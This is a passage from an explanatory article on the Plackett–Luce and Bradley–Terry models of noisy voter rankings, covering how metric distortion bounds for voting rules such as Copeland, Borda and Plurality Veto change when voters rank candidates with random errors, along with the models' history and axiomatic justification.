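# The Plackett–Luce and Bradley–Terry model of noisy voter rankings and its use in social choice

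## How are voting rules judged when voters only submit rankings?

The Plackett–Luce model describes how people rank options with some randomness. It fills a ranking from the top down, and each remaining option's chance of taking the next place is proportional to a positive number called its strength. The Bradley–Terry model applies the same idea to two options at a time. In social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into a single decision, researchers use these models for voters who tend to rank nearby candidates above distant ones but sometimes get the order wrong. Much of the mathematical work on comparing voting rules assumes that voters never get it wrong, and some of its conclusions are strange.

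A ranked ballot lists the candidates from a voter's favourite to their least favourite. It doesn't show how strongly the voter prefers one candidate to another, so somebody who barely prefers A to B can submit the same ballot as somebody who dreads B. The usual justification is that most people can put candidates in order, but few can attach a meaningful number to each. A voting rule takes everybody's rankings and returns a winner or, if the rule is randomised, a probability of winning for each candidate.

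In an example with nine voters and three candidates, four voters rank the candidates A, B, C, three rank them C, B, A, and two rank them B, C, A.

Plurality counts only first places, so A wins with four. Random Dictator picks a voter at random and elects that voter's favourite, so A wins with probability 4/9, C with 3/9 and B with 2/9. Borda gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks them above another candidate, so a candidate's score is their total number of pairwise votes. B wins with 11 points, while A and C get 8 each.

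Copeland's rule builds on an idea of the French mathematician Condorcet, who compared candidates two at a time by majority vote. A candidate who beats every other candidate head to head is a Condorcet winner. In this election, B is the Condorcet winner, beating A 5 to 4 and C 6 to 3. Some elections have no Condorcet winner because majorities can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Copeland's rule elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins, so it elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) traces the rule to the thirteenth-century philosopher Ramon Llull.

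Plurality Veto, a much newer rule (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2022, *PLURALITYVETO*), starts each candidate with a score equal to their number of first-place votes. Voters then take turns, in any order, each subtracting one point from the candidate they like least among those who still have points. The candidate who loses the last remaining point wins. In the example, A starts with four points, but five voters rank A last, and B wins whatever the order of the voters.

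So Plurality elects a candidate whom a majority ranks last, and Borda, Copeland and Plurality Veto all elect B. Theorists traditionally approached such disagreements by listing properties that a good rule should have. Impossibility theorems, of which Kenneth Arrow's is the best known, show that even modest-looking properties can be incompatible, but they give little help in choosing between the rules that remain. An alternative is to measure how bad a rule's winner can be, which requires some account of how much worse off a bad winner leaves the voters.

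### Distance as cost

The account that most of this work uses is spatial. Imagine each voter and each candidate as a point, with one axis running from liberal to conservative, another from libertarian to authoritarian, and as many more as the issues require. The distance d(i, X) between voter i and candidate X is the cost that voter i bears if X wins. The points need not lie in ordinary flat space. Distances only have to be non-negative, the same in both directions, and consistent with the triangle inequality, by which a direct route is never longer than a detour:

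d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z)

*Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah, 2020) also gives a non-political example, in which customers rank possible sites for a new facility and the distance can be literal travel time.

Under *deterministic voting*, every voter ranks the candidates exactly in order of distance, nearest first, and may break ties either way. The literature also calls a *rule* deterministic if it involves no lottery. Random Dictator is a randomised rule, but almost everyone who has studied it has assumed deterministic voting.

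The social cost of a candidate is the sum of all voters' distances to that candidate. The best candidate is the one with the lowest social cost, and a voting rule has to look for that candidate using the rankings alone. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl (2015), in *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences*, proposed to judge a rule by its metric distortion, the largest possible value of

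(social cost of the winner) / (social cost of the best candidate)

over all elections and all arrangements of the points that fit the ballots. For a randomised rule, the numerator is the expected social cost. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always finds the best candidate, and a distortion of 3 means that its winner never costs the voters more than three times the minimum. The notion itself is older, since Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced it in 2006 for voters with utilities, as Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, recount.

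The assumption that political opinions form a metric space is weaker than it looks, because every set of rankings is consistent with some arrangement of points, as Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl proved. Cai and colleagues add that a rule uses only the rankings, so a guarantee has to hold in every space that fits them. They read low distortion mainly as evidence that a rule does not behave unreasonably, and only secondarily as a claim about real electorates. The spatial model does assume that a unit of distance counts the same for every voter.

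### Why no deterministic rule gets below 3

An example with two candidates shows how much information rankings can leave out. Candidates B and W are at distance 1 from each other. Half of the voters are exactly at B, and the other half are just past the midpoint, slightly closer to W than to B. The first half rank B first and the second half rank W first, so the vote is tied. Suppose the rule breaks the tie in favour of W.

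Averaged over all voters, B would have cost 0.25, since half of them are at distance 0 and half at distance of about 0.5. W costs 0.5 for the half standing at B, who are at distance 1, plus 0.25 for the others. The ratio is

(0.25 + 0.5) / 0.25 = 3

A rule that favours B in a tie does no better, because the mirror image of this arrangement produces the same split of ballots with W as the better candidate. Every deterministic rule therefore has distortion of at least 3. This happens because voters near the midpoint hardly care who wins, but their ballots count as much as those of voters who are much worse off if W wins.

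With two candidates, majority rule never does worse than this, and the reason is worth spelling out because the same argument covers larger elections. Let s be the share of voters who rank W above B. Each of them satisfies d(i, W) ≤ d(i, B), and the triangle inequality gives d(B, W) ≤ d(i, B) + d(i, W), so each of them stands at least half of d(B, W) away from B. That makes B's average cost at least s × d(B, W) / 2. Now compare W with B. The voters who rank W higher lose nothing if W wins, and each of the others loses at most d(B, W). So W's average cost exceeds B's by at most (1 − s) × d(B, W), and dividing gives

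cost(W) / cost(B) ≤ 1 + 2(1 − s) / s

If W has at least half of the votes against B, the right-hand side is at most 3. A Condorcet winner has at least half of the votes against every other candidate, so electing one keeps the ratio at or below 3. The bound rises quickly as s falls, reaching 7 when W has a quarter of the votes against B.

### What each rule can lose

With n voters and m candidates, the results for deterministic voting are as follows.

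| Rule | What it uses from the ballots | Metric distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Random Dictator | One random voter's first choice | 3 (more exactly 3 − 2/n) |
| Plurality Veto | Every voter's first choice and one veto | 3 |
| Copeland | The winner of each pairwise contest | 5 |
| Plurality | Every voter's first choice | 2m − 1 |
| Borda | The vote totals of all pairwise contests | 2m − 1 |

The figure for Plurality follows from the inequality above. A Plurality winner W has at least 1/m of the first places, so at least 1/m of the voters rank it above B, and setting s = 1/m gives 2m − 1. This ratio is reached when 1/m of the voters are near the midpoint between B and W and everyone else is at B, along with m − 2 other candidates almost identical to B. These candidates split the first places with B so that nobody has more than W. With four candidates, three quarters of the voters then get a winner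 at distance 1 even though the other three candidates are almost exactly where they are, and the winner's total distance from all voters is seven times the minimum.

Borda has the same bound, but for a different reason. A voter who prefers B to W adds at least one point to B's lead over W, and a voter who prefers W reduces it by at most m − 1 points. At least 1/m of the voters must therefore prefer W for W to win, which again gives 2m − 1. The bound is achieved by placing the near-copies just behind W instead. The few voters near the midpoint then rank W first and B last, with all the copies in between, and the m − 1 points each of them takes from B's lead offset the single point B gains from every other voter.

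Copeland avoids both problems because, however many candidates there are, the Copeland winner W can lose badly to B only if other evidence favours W. Suppose B beats W head to head. B cannot beat everyone W beats, or B would have more wins than W. Leaving ties aside, some third candidate Y must therefore lose to W and beat B. The two-candidate bound applies to W against Y and to Y against B, so W's cost is at most 3 × 3 = 9 times B's.

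Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl lowered this to 5. Suppose first that Y is at least as far from B as W is. At least half of the voters prefer Y to B, so they are at least d(B, Y) / 2 from B, and B's average distance from the voters is at least d(B, W) / 4. W's average distance is greater by at most d(B, W), so the ratio is at most 5. If Y is closer to B than W is, the rest of the distance needed for the bound comes from voters who rank B first, W second and Y third among the three. None of them can be located at B, because they would then rank Y above W. The same paper shows that some elections reach 5, so the bound is tight.

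The two rules with distortion 3 share one argument. In Plurality Veto, each veto by a voter i cancels one first place, which some voter j had given to their favourite F. Over the whole process this matches every voter i with exactly one partner j. The eventual winner W still had points at the time of the veto, so voter i ranks W at least as high as F. Hence

d(i, W) ≤ d(i, F) ≤ d(i, B) + d(B, j) + d(j, F) ≤ d(i, B) + 2d(j, B)

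where the last step uses the fact that F is j's favourite and so no farther from j than B is. Summing over all the pairs gives a social cost for W of at most three times that of B. For Random Dictator, let j be the voter whom the lottery selects and F the winner. The same inequality, from d(i, F) onwards, gives 3 on average. Anshelevich and Postl (2017), in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences*, obtained the exact value 3 − 2/n. Kizilkaya and Kempe went on to connect the two rules: stop the vetoes after k rounds, elect a candidate with probability proportional to the remaining scores, and the distortion is at most 3 for every k. With k = 0 this is Random Dictator.

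Several other well-known rules fall in between or do worse. Single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, has a distortion that grows no faster than the logarithm of m. The distortion of Ranked Pairs, which locks in pairwise victories from the largest to the smallest, grows like the square root of m, although the 2015 paper had conjectured that it would be 3. Approval-style rules that give one point to each of a voter's top k candidates can have a distortion of 2n − 1, which increases with the number of voters.

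### An odd ranking of rules

Random Dictator has a better metric distortion guarantee than Copeland, 3 against 5, yet few people would choose it over Copeland for an actual election. Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, treat this as a sign that the framework does not match ordinary intuitions about voting rules. Copeland uses every pairwise contest and always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists, while Random Dictator uses only the first choice on one randomly chosen ballot. Anshelevich and Postl were surprised by their result for Random Dictator, partly because Plurality, the obvious rule without a lottery that uses the same first choices, does so much worse. Surprisingly, Borda also has no better guarantee than Plurality, even though it uses all the pairwise totals.

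Random Dictator's distortion of 3 is an average over the lottery, and individual draws can be much worse. If all voters but one stand at B and the last stands just past the midpoint towards W, there is a one in n chance that the winner's total distance from the voters is 2n − 1 times the minimum. Copeland's distortion can reach 5 only when there is no Condorcet winner, which, leaving ties aside, never happens when all voters and candidates lie on a single line. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules*, proved that no deterministic rule can achieve a distortion below 3.1828 if it uses only the share of voters on each side of every pairwise contest. They also constructed one that achieves 3.8284.

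None of that accounts for Plurality Veto, which involves no lottery, uses only two pieces of information from each voter, and still beats Copeland.

Gkatzelis and colleagues proved in 2020 that a deterministic rule can achieve a distortion of 3, the best possible, and a later rule, Plurality Veto, achieves it with a much simpler proof. Randomised rules can do better. In the two-candidate example, tossing a coin gives a total distance of only twice the minimum on average, though more elaborate elections show that no randomised rule can guarantee a distortion below 2.11264. *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) came close to that limit, and Cai and colleagues have since lowered the figure to 2.1248, the lowest in the summary of known results in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026).

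All of these guarantees assume that ballots are accurate. The proof for Plurality Veto and Random Dictator fails at its last step if a voter's first choice is not their nearest candidate, and with many candidates on the ballot, a few such errors could put a very distant one in first place. The bad examples for the other rules also depend on accuracy, because they need a whole block of voters just past the midpoint who all rank W above B. Real voters in that position would more plausibly split. Goyal and Sarmasarkar attribute the randomness in votes to people's limited time and attention for comparing candidates and to their having only rough impressions of where the candidates stand. How does the distortion of each rule change if voters sometimes rank two candidates in the wrong order, most often when the two are almost equally far away?

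## How does the model turn distances into a random ranking?

To answer that, we need an exact rule for how often voters make mistakes. In the model of Goyal and Sarmasarkar, a candidate X at distance d(i, X) from voter i has, for that voter, the strength

s(i, X) = d(i, X)^(−θ)

The exponent θ is a positive number, the same for every voter, and a candidate who is twice as far away has 2^θ times less strength. The voter fills the ranking from the top down, drawing each place in proportion to strength, so the probability of a complete ranking is a product with one fraction for each place. With three candidates,

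P(A first, B second, C third) = s_A / (s_A + s_B + s_C) × s_B / (s_B + s_C)

This is the Plackett–Luce model. Each voter draws a ranking independently of the others.

With only two candidates there is a single draw, and writing d_A and d_B for the voter's two distances gives the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A above B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B) = 1 / (1 + (d_A/d_B)^θ)

The odds of A against B are (d_B/d_A)^θ to 1, so only the ratio of the distances matters. The logarithm of the odds is x = θ × ln(d_B/d_A). The formula is equivalent to the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that statisticians commonly use to turn any number into a probability.

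### What the exponent does

The table gives the probability that a voter ranks the nearer of two candidates higher.

| Farther distance ÷ nearer distance | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 4 | θ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 52.4% | 54.8% | 59.4% | 72.2% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 80.0% | 94.1% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 96.2% | 99.8% | over 99.99% |

Doubling θ squares the odds. When one candidate is twice as far away as the other, the odds are 4 to 1 at θ = 2 and 16 to 1 at θ = 4.

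If two candidates are at 0 and 1 on a line, voters at −0.25, −1 and −10 are all exactly one unit closer to the candidate at 0, and under deterministic voting they all rank that candidate first. But their distance ratios are 5, 2 and 1.1, so at θ = 2 they do so with probability 96%, 80% and 55%. The last probability is close to even because both candidates are almost equally far from the voter at −10. Near the midpoint, a voter who is 0.49 from W and 0.51 from B ranks W higher with probability 52% at θ = 2 and 60% at θ = 10. Midpoint voters therefore no longer vote as a block, which the bad examples for deterministic voting relied on.

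As θ approaches 0, every strength approaches 1 and all rankings become equally likely, so each pairwise comparison is a coin flip. As θ goes to infinity, the odds in favour of the nearer candidate grow without limit and the model approaches deterministic voting, but much more slowly for pairs at similar distances. A voter ranks the nearer candidate first 99% of the time at a θ of about 6.6 if the other candidate is twice as far away, but only at a θ of about 48 if the other is 10% farther away. A voter at equal distances from two candidates flips a coin at every θ, whereas deterministic voting allows all such voters to break the tie the same way, which can be used to construct worst-case examples.

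The formulas are defined for any positive θ. Goyal and Sarmasarkar assume θ > 1 because their proofs require it, but they remark that essentially the same calculations recover the guarantees at θ = 1.

A voter at distance zero from a candidate needs separate treatment, since the candidate's strength would be infinite. Such a voter always ranks that candidate above everyone at a positive distance, as the formula implies in the limit. Voters located exactly at B therefore never rank a more distant W above B, however noisy the rest of the electorate is. If several candidates are at distance zero, the voter orders them uniformly at random, which is a convention because a ratio of two zeros is undefined.

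### A ranking of three candidates

Suppose a voter is at distances 1, 2 and 4 from A, B and C, and θ = 2. The strengths are 1, 1/4 and 1/16. Only their proportions matter, so we can write them as 16, 4 and 1, which add up to 21.

| Ranking | First draw × second draw | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 16/21 × 4/5 | 61.0% |
| A, C, B | 16/21 × 1/5 | 15.2% |
| B, A, C | 4/21 × 16/17 | 17.9% |
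| B, C, A | 4/21 × 1/17 | 1.1% |
| C, A, B | 1/21 × 4/5 | 3.8% |
| C, B, A | 1/21 × 1/5 | 1.0% |

The correct ranking is by far the most likely, but almost four in ten voters at this position would submit a different one. A is above B in the rankings ABC, ACB and CAB, whose probabilities add up to 84/105, or exactly 0.8. The Bradley–Terry formula for A and B alone gives the same probability, 16/(16 + 4).

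That agreement holds wherever C is. At the first draw that picks either A or B, A is s_A/s_B times as likely to be picked as B, regardless of which candidates have already gone, so the chance that A comes up before B is always s_A/(s_A + s_B). If C moves closer, to distance 0.5, for instance, the strengths of A, B and C become 16, 4 and 64. The voter now ranks A first with probability 16/84, or 19%, down from 76%, but still places A above B with probability 0.8.

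Adding a candidate can greatly change the first choices that Plurality, Random Dictator and Plurality Veto rely on, but it does not change the pairwise comparisons between existing candidates that Borda and Copeland use.

### Noise in the voter's perception

There is another way to generate exactly the same rankings, and it may be a more natural description of a person. Suppose that the voter forms an impression of each candidate,

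impression of X = −θ × ln d(i, X) + noise

and then simply sorts the candidates from the best impression to the worst. The noise is drawn separately for each candidate from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, for which the probability of a value of at most x is exp(−e^(−x)). Economists call a model of this type, in which people maximise a value that contains a random part, a random utility model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, credit John Yellott with the 1977 result that Gumbel noise gives the Plackett–Luce distribution for whole rankings.

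A race between alarm clocks shows why sorting once is equivalent to drawing candidates one at a time. Each candidate has an alarm that can ring at any moment, at an average rate equal to the candidate's strength, which is 16 times an hour for A, 4 for B and 1 for C. Of the 21 rings expected in an hour, 16 are A's, so A's alarm rings first with probability 16/21. The time an alarm has already waited doesn't change its chance of ringing in the next moment. So if A's alarm rings first, the race between B and C is the same as it was at the start, and B's alarm rings before C's with probability 4/5. Sorting the candidates by when their alarms first ring therefore produces a Plackett–Luce ranking.

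If a candidate's alarm first rings at time T, the impression of that candidate is −ln T. This equals the logarithm of the candidate's strength, −θ × ln d, plus Gumbel noise. An earlier ring means a higher impression, so sorting the impressions from high to low puts the candidates in the order in which their alarms ring.

For two candidates, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, also give a direct calculation. The impression of a candidate with strength s is at most x with probability exp(−s × e^(−x)). Multiply the density of A's impression by the probability that B's is lower, and add up over all x:

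P(A above B) = ∫ s_A × e^(−x) × exp(−(s_A + s_B) × e^(−x)) dx = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

The integrand is s_A/(s_A + s_B) times the density of a Gumbel variable with strength s_A + s_B. A density integrates to 1, so the integral equals s_A/(s_A + s_B).

θ also describes how accurately voters judge distances. Since −θ × ln d + noise equals −θ × ln(d × e^(−noise/θ)), the voter in effect multiplies each distance by a random factor and ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest by the results. Half of these factors lie between 0.54 and 1.18 at θ = 2, and between 0.88 and 1.03 at θ = 10. Because the errors are proportional to distance, they tend to be larger for remote candidates than for nearby ones. This fits the idea that voters have only rough impressions of where candidates stand, but the model also makes the strong assumption that a voter's errors for two very similar candidates are unrelated.

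The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that one candidate ranks above another, but different distributions over full rankings can satisfy it. Hamilton and colleagues describe a different process that does so, in which each candidate gets a random score from an exponential distribution whose mean is the candidate's strength, and the higher score wins. Ranking three candidates by these scores would keep every pairwise probability the same, but in the example above A would come first with probability 79% instead of 76%. Goyal and Sarmasarkar therefore prove their general upper bounds for Plurality, Copeland and Random Dictator over all ranking distributions with the right pairwise probabilities. For Borda and Plurality Veto, they assume the Plackett–Luce model itself.

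### Where the model came from

The idea of noisy impressions predates the formula's use in voting by most of a century. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone considered an observer who compares pairs of weights, shades of grey or samples of handwriting. Because the same observer gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions, Thurstone concluded that the perception of each item fluctuates. The observer picks whichever item seems greater at that moment. Thurstone defined the psychological scale as the one on which these fluctuations follow a normal distribution. He had no proof that the normal curve was right. He suggested trying other shapes and wrote that showing which one fits best might be the most fundamental discovery in psychological measurement.

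Replacing Thurstone's normal noise with Gumbel noise gives the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton and colleagues present a rationale for the change that Thompson and Singh published in 1967. If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, its distribution is approximately normal, but if it is the largest of them, its distribution is often Gumbel. The choice rarely matters in practice, since Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fitted models are usually very similar, but the models do differ in how often they predict rare mistakes. Suppose one candidate is five times as far from a voter as another. At θ = 4, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the voter will rank the farther candidate higher on about one ballot in 630. With normal noise, scaled to match the logistic curve as closely as possible in the middle, the figure is about one in 13,000. Mistakes this rare are negligible between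 two candidates, but they could add up on a ballot with a great many distant candidates.

The formula first appeared in work on chess. Tournaments ranked players by their number of wins, and the mathematician Ernst Zermelo objected in 1928 that this favours mediocrity. If a master beats n weak players once each, and the weak players also play one another, the master has n wins and the others average (n − 1)/2. When n is large, the master's score is therefore only about twice theirs, however good the master is. Zermelo instead gave each player a positive "playing strength" u and set the probability that player r beats player s to u_r/(u_r + u_s). He then looked for the strengths that made the observed results most probable, and applied the method to the New York tournament of 1924. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928 (= 1929)*, which accompanies an English translation of Zermelo's paper,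 finds it interesting that Zermelo asserted the formula without deriving it. Later authors mostly overlooked him, even though the rating system that chess still uses is based on the same model.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the formula independently in 1952. They wanted to analyse experiments in which people compare items two at a time because no natural measuring scale exists. Taste tests are one example, and judging many samples at once also tires the senses. Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* (1982) describes their approach as a heuristic extension of the two-item case, in which the probability of choosing each item measures its worth.

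A more principled justification came from R. Duncan Luce in 1959. Luce's choice axiom concerns the probability of choosing an item from a full list T and from a shorter list S taken from it:

P(choose X from S) = P(choose X from T) / P(choose any member of S from T)

Removing items from the list therefore leaves the odds between the remaining items unchanged. Hamilton and colleagues reproduce the short proof that the axiom holds if and only if every item has a fixed strength and is chosen with probability proportional to it. One direction is nearly immediate, since the probabilities of choosing each item from the full list can serve as the strengths. In the example with A, B and C, these are 16/21, 4/21 and 1/21. Removing C gives A a probability of 16/20, as before.

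Luce's axiom has a well-known weakness called the red bus–blue bus problem, which Fang and colleagues mention. Suppose a commuter drives half of the time and takes a red bus the other half, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. The axiom requires equal odds between the car and each bus, so it implies that the commuter now drives only a third of the time. The sensible prediction is that the commuter still drives half of the time and the two buses split the other half. Similarly, when a candidate enters an election right next to a rival, the model predicts too few first choices for the other candidates. Fang and colleagues say that researchers often accept the assumption anyway because it makes the mathematics tractable.

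Applying Luce's rule repeatedly to the remaining alternatives produces a full ranking. Robin Plackett studied such probability models for complete orderings in a 1975 article, *The Analysis of Permutations*, and the ranking model is named after Luce and Plackett.

### Strengths that differ from voter to voter

In most of this earlier work, each item has a single strength that is the same for every observer, as with Zermelo's chess players. Statisticians who apply the Plackett–Luce model to rankings by many people usually assume this too, so in their models everyone is trying to perceive the same underlying order and people disagree only because of noise.

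Thurstone was fairly comfortable with moving from one observer who makes many comparisons to many observers who make one each, but he saw that this might fail if the observers fall into camps biased for or against certain features of the items, and an electorate is made up of such camps.

A small experiment by Bradley and Terry shows the difference. Two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets, and each judge compared every pair of diets five times. The first judge preferred diet 1 in one of the ten comparisons that included it, and the second judge preferred it in seven. Bradley reports the diets' strengths separately for each judge, scaled to add up to 1 apart from rounding.

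| | Diet 1 | Diet 2 | Diet 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Second judge | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Both judges pooled | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.33 |

The pooled strengths do not describe either judge's preferences. In the pooled data, the differences between diets were small enough to have arisen by chance, and Bradley attributed the strong overall effect to disagreement between the judges.

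In Goyal and Sarmasarkar's model, each voter's strengths come from that voter's own distances to the candidates, so strengths differ across voters and only θ is the same for everyone. A candidate can be very strong for voters nearby and very weak for voters far away. Voters disagree both because they stand in different places and because each of them makes mistakes.

This matters for majority cycles. With one set of strengths for everybody, the stronger of two candidates always has a better than even chance, so in a large electorate the majorities line up with the strengths and cannot form a cycle. With personal strengths they can. Take three equally large groups of voters with these distances to the candidates:

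| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Group 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

At θ = 2, voters in groups 1 and 3 rank A above B with probability 80%, and voters in group 2 do so with probability 1/17, or about 6%. A therefore gets an average of 55% against B. By the symmetry of the table, B gets 55% against C, and C gets 55% against A. Under deterministic voting, each of these majorities would be two thirds. The noise brings the contests much closer to a tie, but there is still no Condorcet winner.

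## Why use a power of distance?

Any strength that falls with distance would make voters favour nearby candidates, and work on the Plackett–Luce model often uses an exponential. Goyal and Sarmasarkar arrived at powers by imposing three axioms on the probability that a voter i ranks A above B.

*Scale-freeness* means that multiplying every distance in the election by the same number leaves this probability unchanged. Goyal and Sarmasarkar want the noise to have this property because distortion has it too. Distortion is a ratio of total distances, so doubling every distance changes neither which candidate is best nor the ratio of the winner's total distance to the best candidate's.

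*Independence of other candidates* means that the probability of ranking A above B depends on the voter's distances to A and B but not to other candidates. *Strict monotonicity* means that this probability rises whenever B moves farther away while A stays at the same positive distance. Deterministic voting is scale-free and independent of other candidates, but it isn't strictly monotone. Once B is farther away than A, the voter is certain to rank A higher, so moving B even farther away doesn't change the probability.

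### Mallows and the exponential

The Mallows model is a standard alternative to Plackett–Luce. It starts from the correct ranking, which here is the order of distance, and swaps each pair of candidates with the same probability p, where p is less than 1/2. If the resulting comparisons form a cycle, the process starts again. Every pair in the wrong order therefore makes a ranking less likely by a factor φ = p/(1 − p). For two candidates who are k places apart in the correct ranking, Goyal and Sarmasarkar give a formula equivalent to

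P(nearer above farther) = (k + 1)/(1 − φ^(k+1)) − k/(1 − φ^k)

Suppose p = 1/3, so that φ = 1/2, and a voter is at distances 1, 2 and 4 from A, B and C. A and C are two places apart in the correct ranking, and the voter ranks A above C with probability 16/21, or 76%. If B moves from distance 2 to distance 5, A and C become neighbours in the correct ranking and the probability drops to 67%, even though neither of them has moved. The model is therefore not independent of other candidates. It isn't strictly monotone either, since C could move from 4 to 4,000 without changing any probability as long as the order stays the same. It is scale-free, because stretching all distances equally preserves their order.

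The Plackett–Luce model with strength e^(−d) is strictly monotone and independent of other candidates, but the odds of A against B are e^(d_B − d_A), which depend on the difference between the distances rather than their ratio. The table gives the probability that a voter ranks A above B when B is twice as far away as A.

| Distances to A and B | Strength e^(−d) | Strength d^(−2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 52.5% | 80% |
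| 1 and 2 | 73.1% | 80% |
| 10 and 20 | over 99.99% | 80% |

If a voter must travel 1 mile to one alternative and 2 miles to another, the exponential model gives a 73% probability that the voter ranks the nearer one higher. Measuring the same distances in kilometres raises that probability to 83%, although nothing about the voter has changed.

Exponential strengths would make the worst-case distortion infinite for any fixed number of voters. If all voters are located at B and the only other candidate, W, is at a tiny distance ε from them, each vote approaches a fair coin flip as ε shrinks. W then wins a majority vote almost half of the time, even though its social cost is positive and B's is zero. A coefficient in the exponent doesn't help, because the worst case includes arbitrarily small distances. With powers of distance, voters located at B always rank B first, so B wins in this example.

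### Why only a power will do

Powers of distance satisfy all three axioms. They are also the only functions of distance that make the Plackett–Luce model scale-free.

Suppose a candidate at distance x has strength s(x), where s is positive, continuous and decreasing. The odds of A against B are then s(d_A)/s(d_B), and scale-freeness requires

s(κx)/s(κy) = s(x)/s(y)

for all positive x, y and κ. Set y = 1 and write f(x) = s(x)/s(1). The condition becomes

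f(κx) = f(κ) × f(x)

so f turns products into products. Taking logarithms turns them into sums. With h(t) = ln f(e^t),

h(t + u) = h(t) + h(u)

Adding h(1) to itself p times gives h(p) = p × h(1) for any whole number p. Adding h(p/q) to itself q times also gives h(p), so h(p/q) = (p/q) × h(1). The equation also implies h(0) = 0 and h(−t) = −h(t), which covers negative fractions. Fractions lie arbitrarily close to every real number and h is continuous, so h(t) = t × h(1) for every t. Since s is decreasing, h(1) is negative, and we can call it −θ. Then f(x) = e^(−θ ln x) = x^(−θ), and

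s(x) = c × x^(−θ), with c = s(1)

The constant c cancels out of every probability, which leaves θ as the only free parameter. The axioms don't fix its value or require it to be the same for every voter. An attentive voter could have a θ of 10 and a distracted one a θ of 1.5 without violating the axioms, so a common θ is a separate assumption.

### Shops, contests and neckties

The formula had already appeared in several fields that have little to do with voting. *A Probabilistic Analysis of Shopping Center Trade Areas* (Huff, 1963) used it to predict where people shop. A store with floor area S at distance D from a customer's home has a strength of S^a × D^(−b), and the customer picks each store with probability proportional to its strength. If all stores are the same size, this is the first draw of the voter model with θ = b.

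Huff gave size and distance each an exponent because they matter to different degrees for different products. He did not derive the power from an axiom, and the exponents' values come from surveys of shoppers. Huff and McCallum (2008), in *Calibrating the Huff Model Using ArcGIS Business Analyst*, expect a larger distance exponent for convenience products than for specialty goods, presumably because people are less willing to travel far for convenience products. They also criticize analysts for often picking the exponents arbitrarily instead of estimating them.

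The argument most similar to the one from axioms comes from the economics of contests, such as lobbying battles and wars, in which the parties spend effort to raise their chances of winning. *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) starts from an independence condition much like Luce's choice axiom, under which the efforts of third parties don't affect the contest between any two. This leads to a form in which each party wins with probability f(own effort) divided by the sum of f over all parties. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) explains how a further condition determines f. It is a power if the probabilities stay the same when everyone's effort is multiplied by the same number, and an exponential if they stay the same when the same amount is added to everyone's effort.

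The power and exponential models differ in whether the ratio or the difference of a voter's distances to two candidates matters. In the exponential model, a voter at distances 1 and 2 from the candidates behaves exactly like one at distances 100 and 101. In the power model, that same voter behaves exactly like one at distances 100 and 200.

Jia and colleagues also consider contests in which each party's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor, and the best performance wins. They report that, with three or more parties and independent factors, the power formula holds only if the factors follow an inverse exponential distribution. In the voter model, a candidate's closeness, 1/d, takes the place of effort. Adding Gumbel noise to −θ × ln d amounts to multiplying closeness by e^(noise/θ), which has an inverse exponential distribution, so the power formula limits the choice of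 noise.

In the third case, θ = 2. Tamuz, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel*, asked online workers questions of the form "is object a more similar to b or to c?" about letters of the alphabet, neckties and floor tiles. From the answers, their algorithm placed the objects as points in space, using the formula

P(a is more similar to b) = d(a, c)² / (d(a, b)² + d(a, c)²)

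This is the Bradley–Terry formula with *a* as the voter. It was chosen because many human perceptual systems are insensitive to scale. The answers were very noisy. Two people agreed 68% of the time on a random question about neckties, and only 58% of the time on one about letters.

Tamuz and colleagues also tried an exponential model, which fitted the answers well and picked up much the same features, such as whether a letter is a vowel, so the data did not single out the scale-free power formula. The power formula was better for choosing what to ask next. Suppose we want to find out whether somebody's hair has length x or x + 1. Under the exponential model, large contrasts are the most informative, so we would compare them with a bald person and somebody whose hair has length 2x + 1. Under the scale-free model, we would ideally compare them with people whose hair has lengths x and x + 1,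 which seems much more sensible. This is some evidence that ratios describe human judgements better, though it comes from comparisons of hair and neckties, not of candidates.

### Other functions of the ratio

The proof above assumed that candidates have strengths. Without that assumption, the axioms allow more. Independence makes the probability a function of d_A and d_B alone, and scale-freeness lets us divide both by d_A, so if all voters follow the same rule,

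P(A above B) = g(d_B/d_A)

for some increasing function g. Because one of the two candidates must come out on top, g(r) + g(1/r) = 1. The Bradley–Terry model is the case g(r) = r^θ/(1 + r^θ), but Thurstone's normal noise, applied to the logarithm of distance, would satisfy the axioms as well.

The May 2024 version of Goyal and Sarmasarkar's paper included another example, *pairwise quantal voting*. It borrows from quantal response theory, an economic model of people who choose better options more often but not always. With r = d_B/d_A and a positive constant λ,

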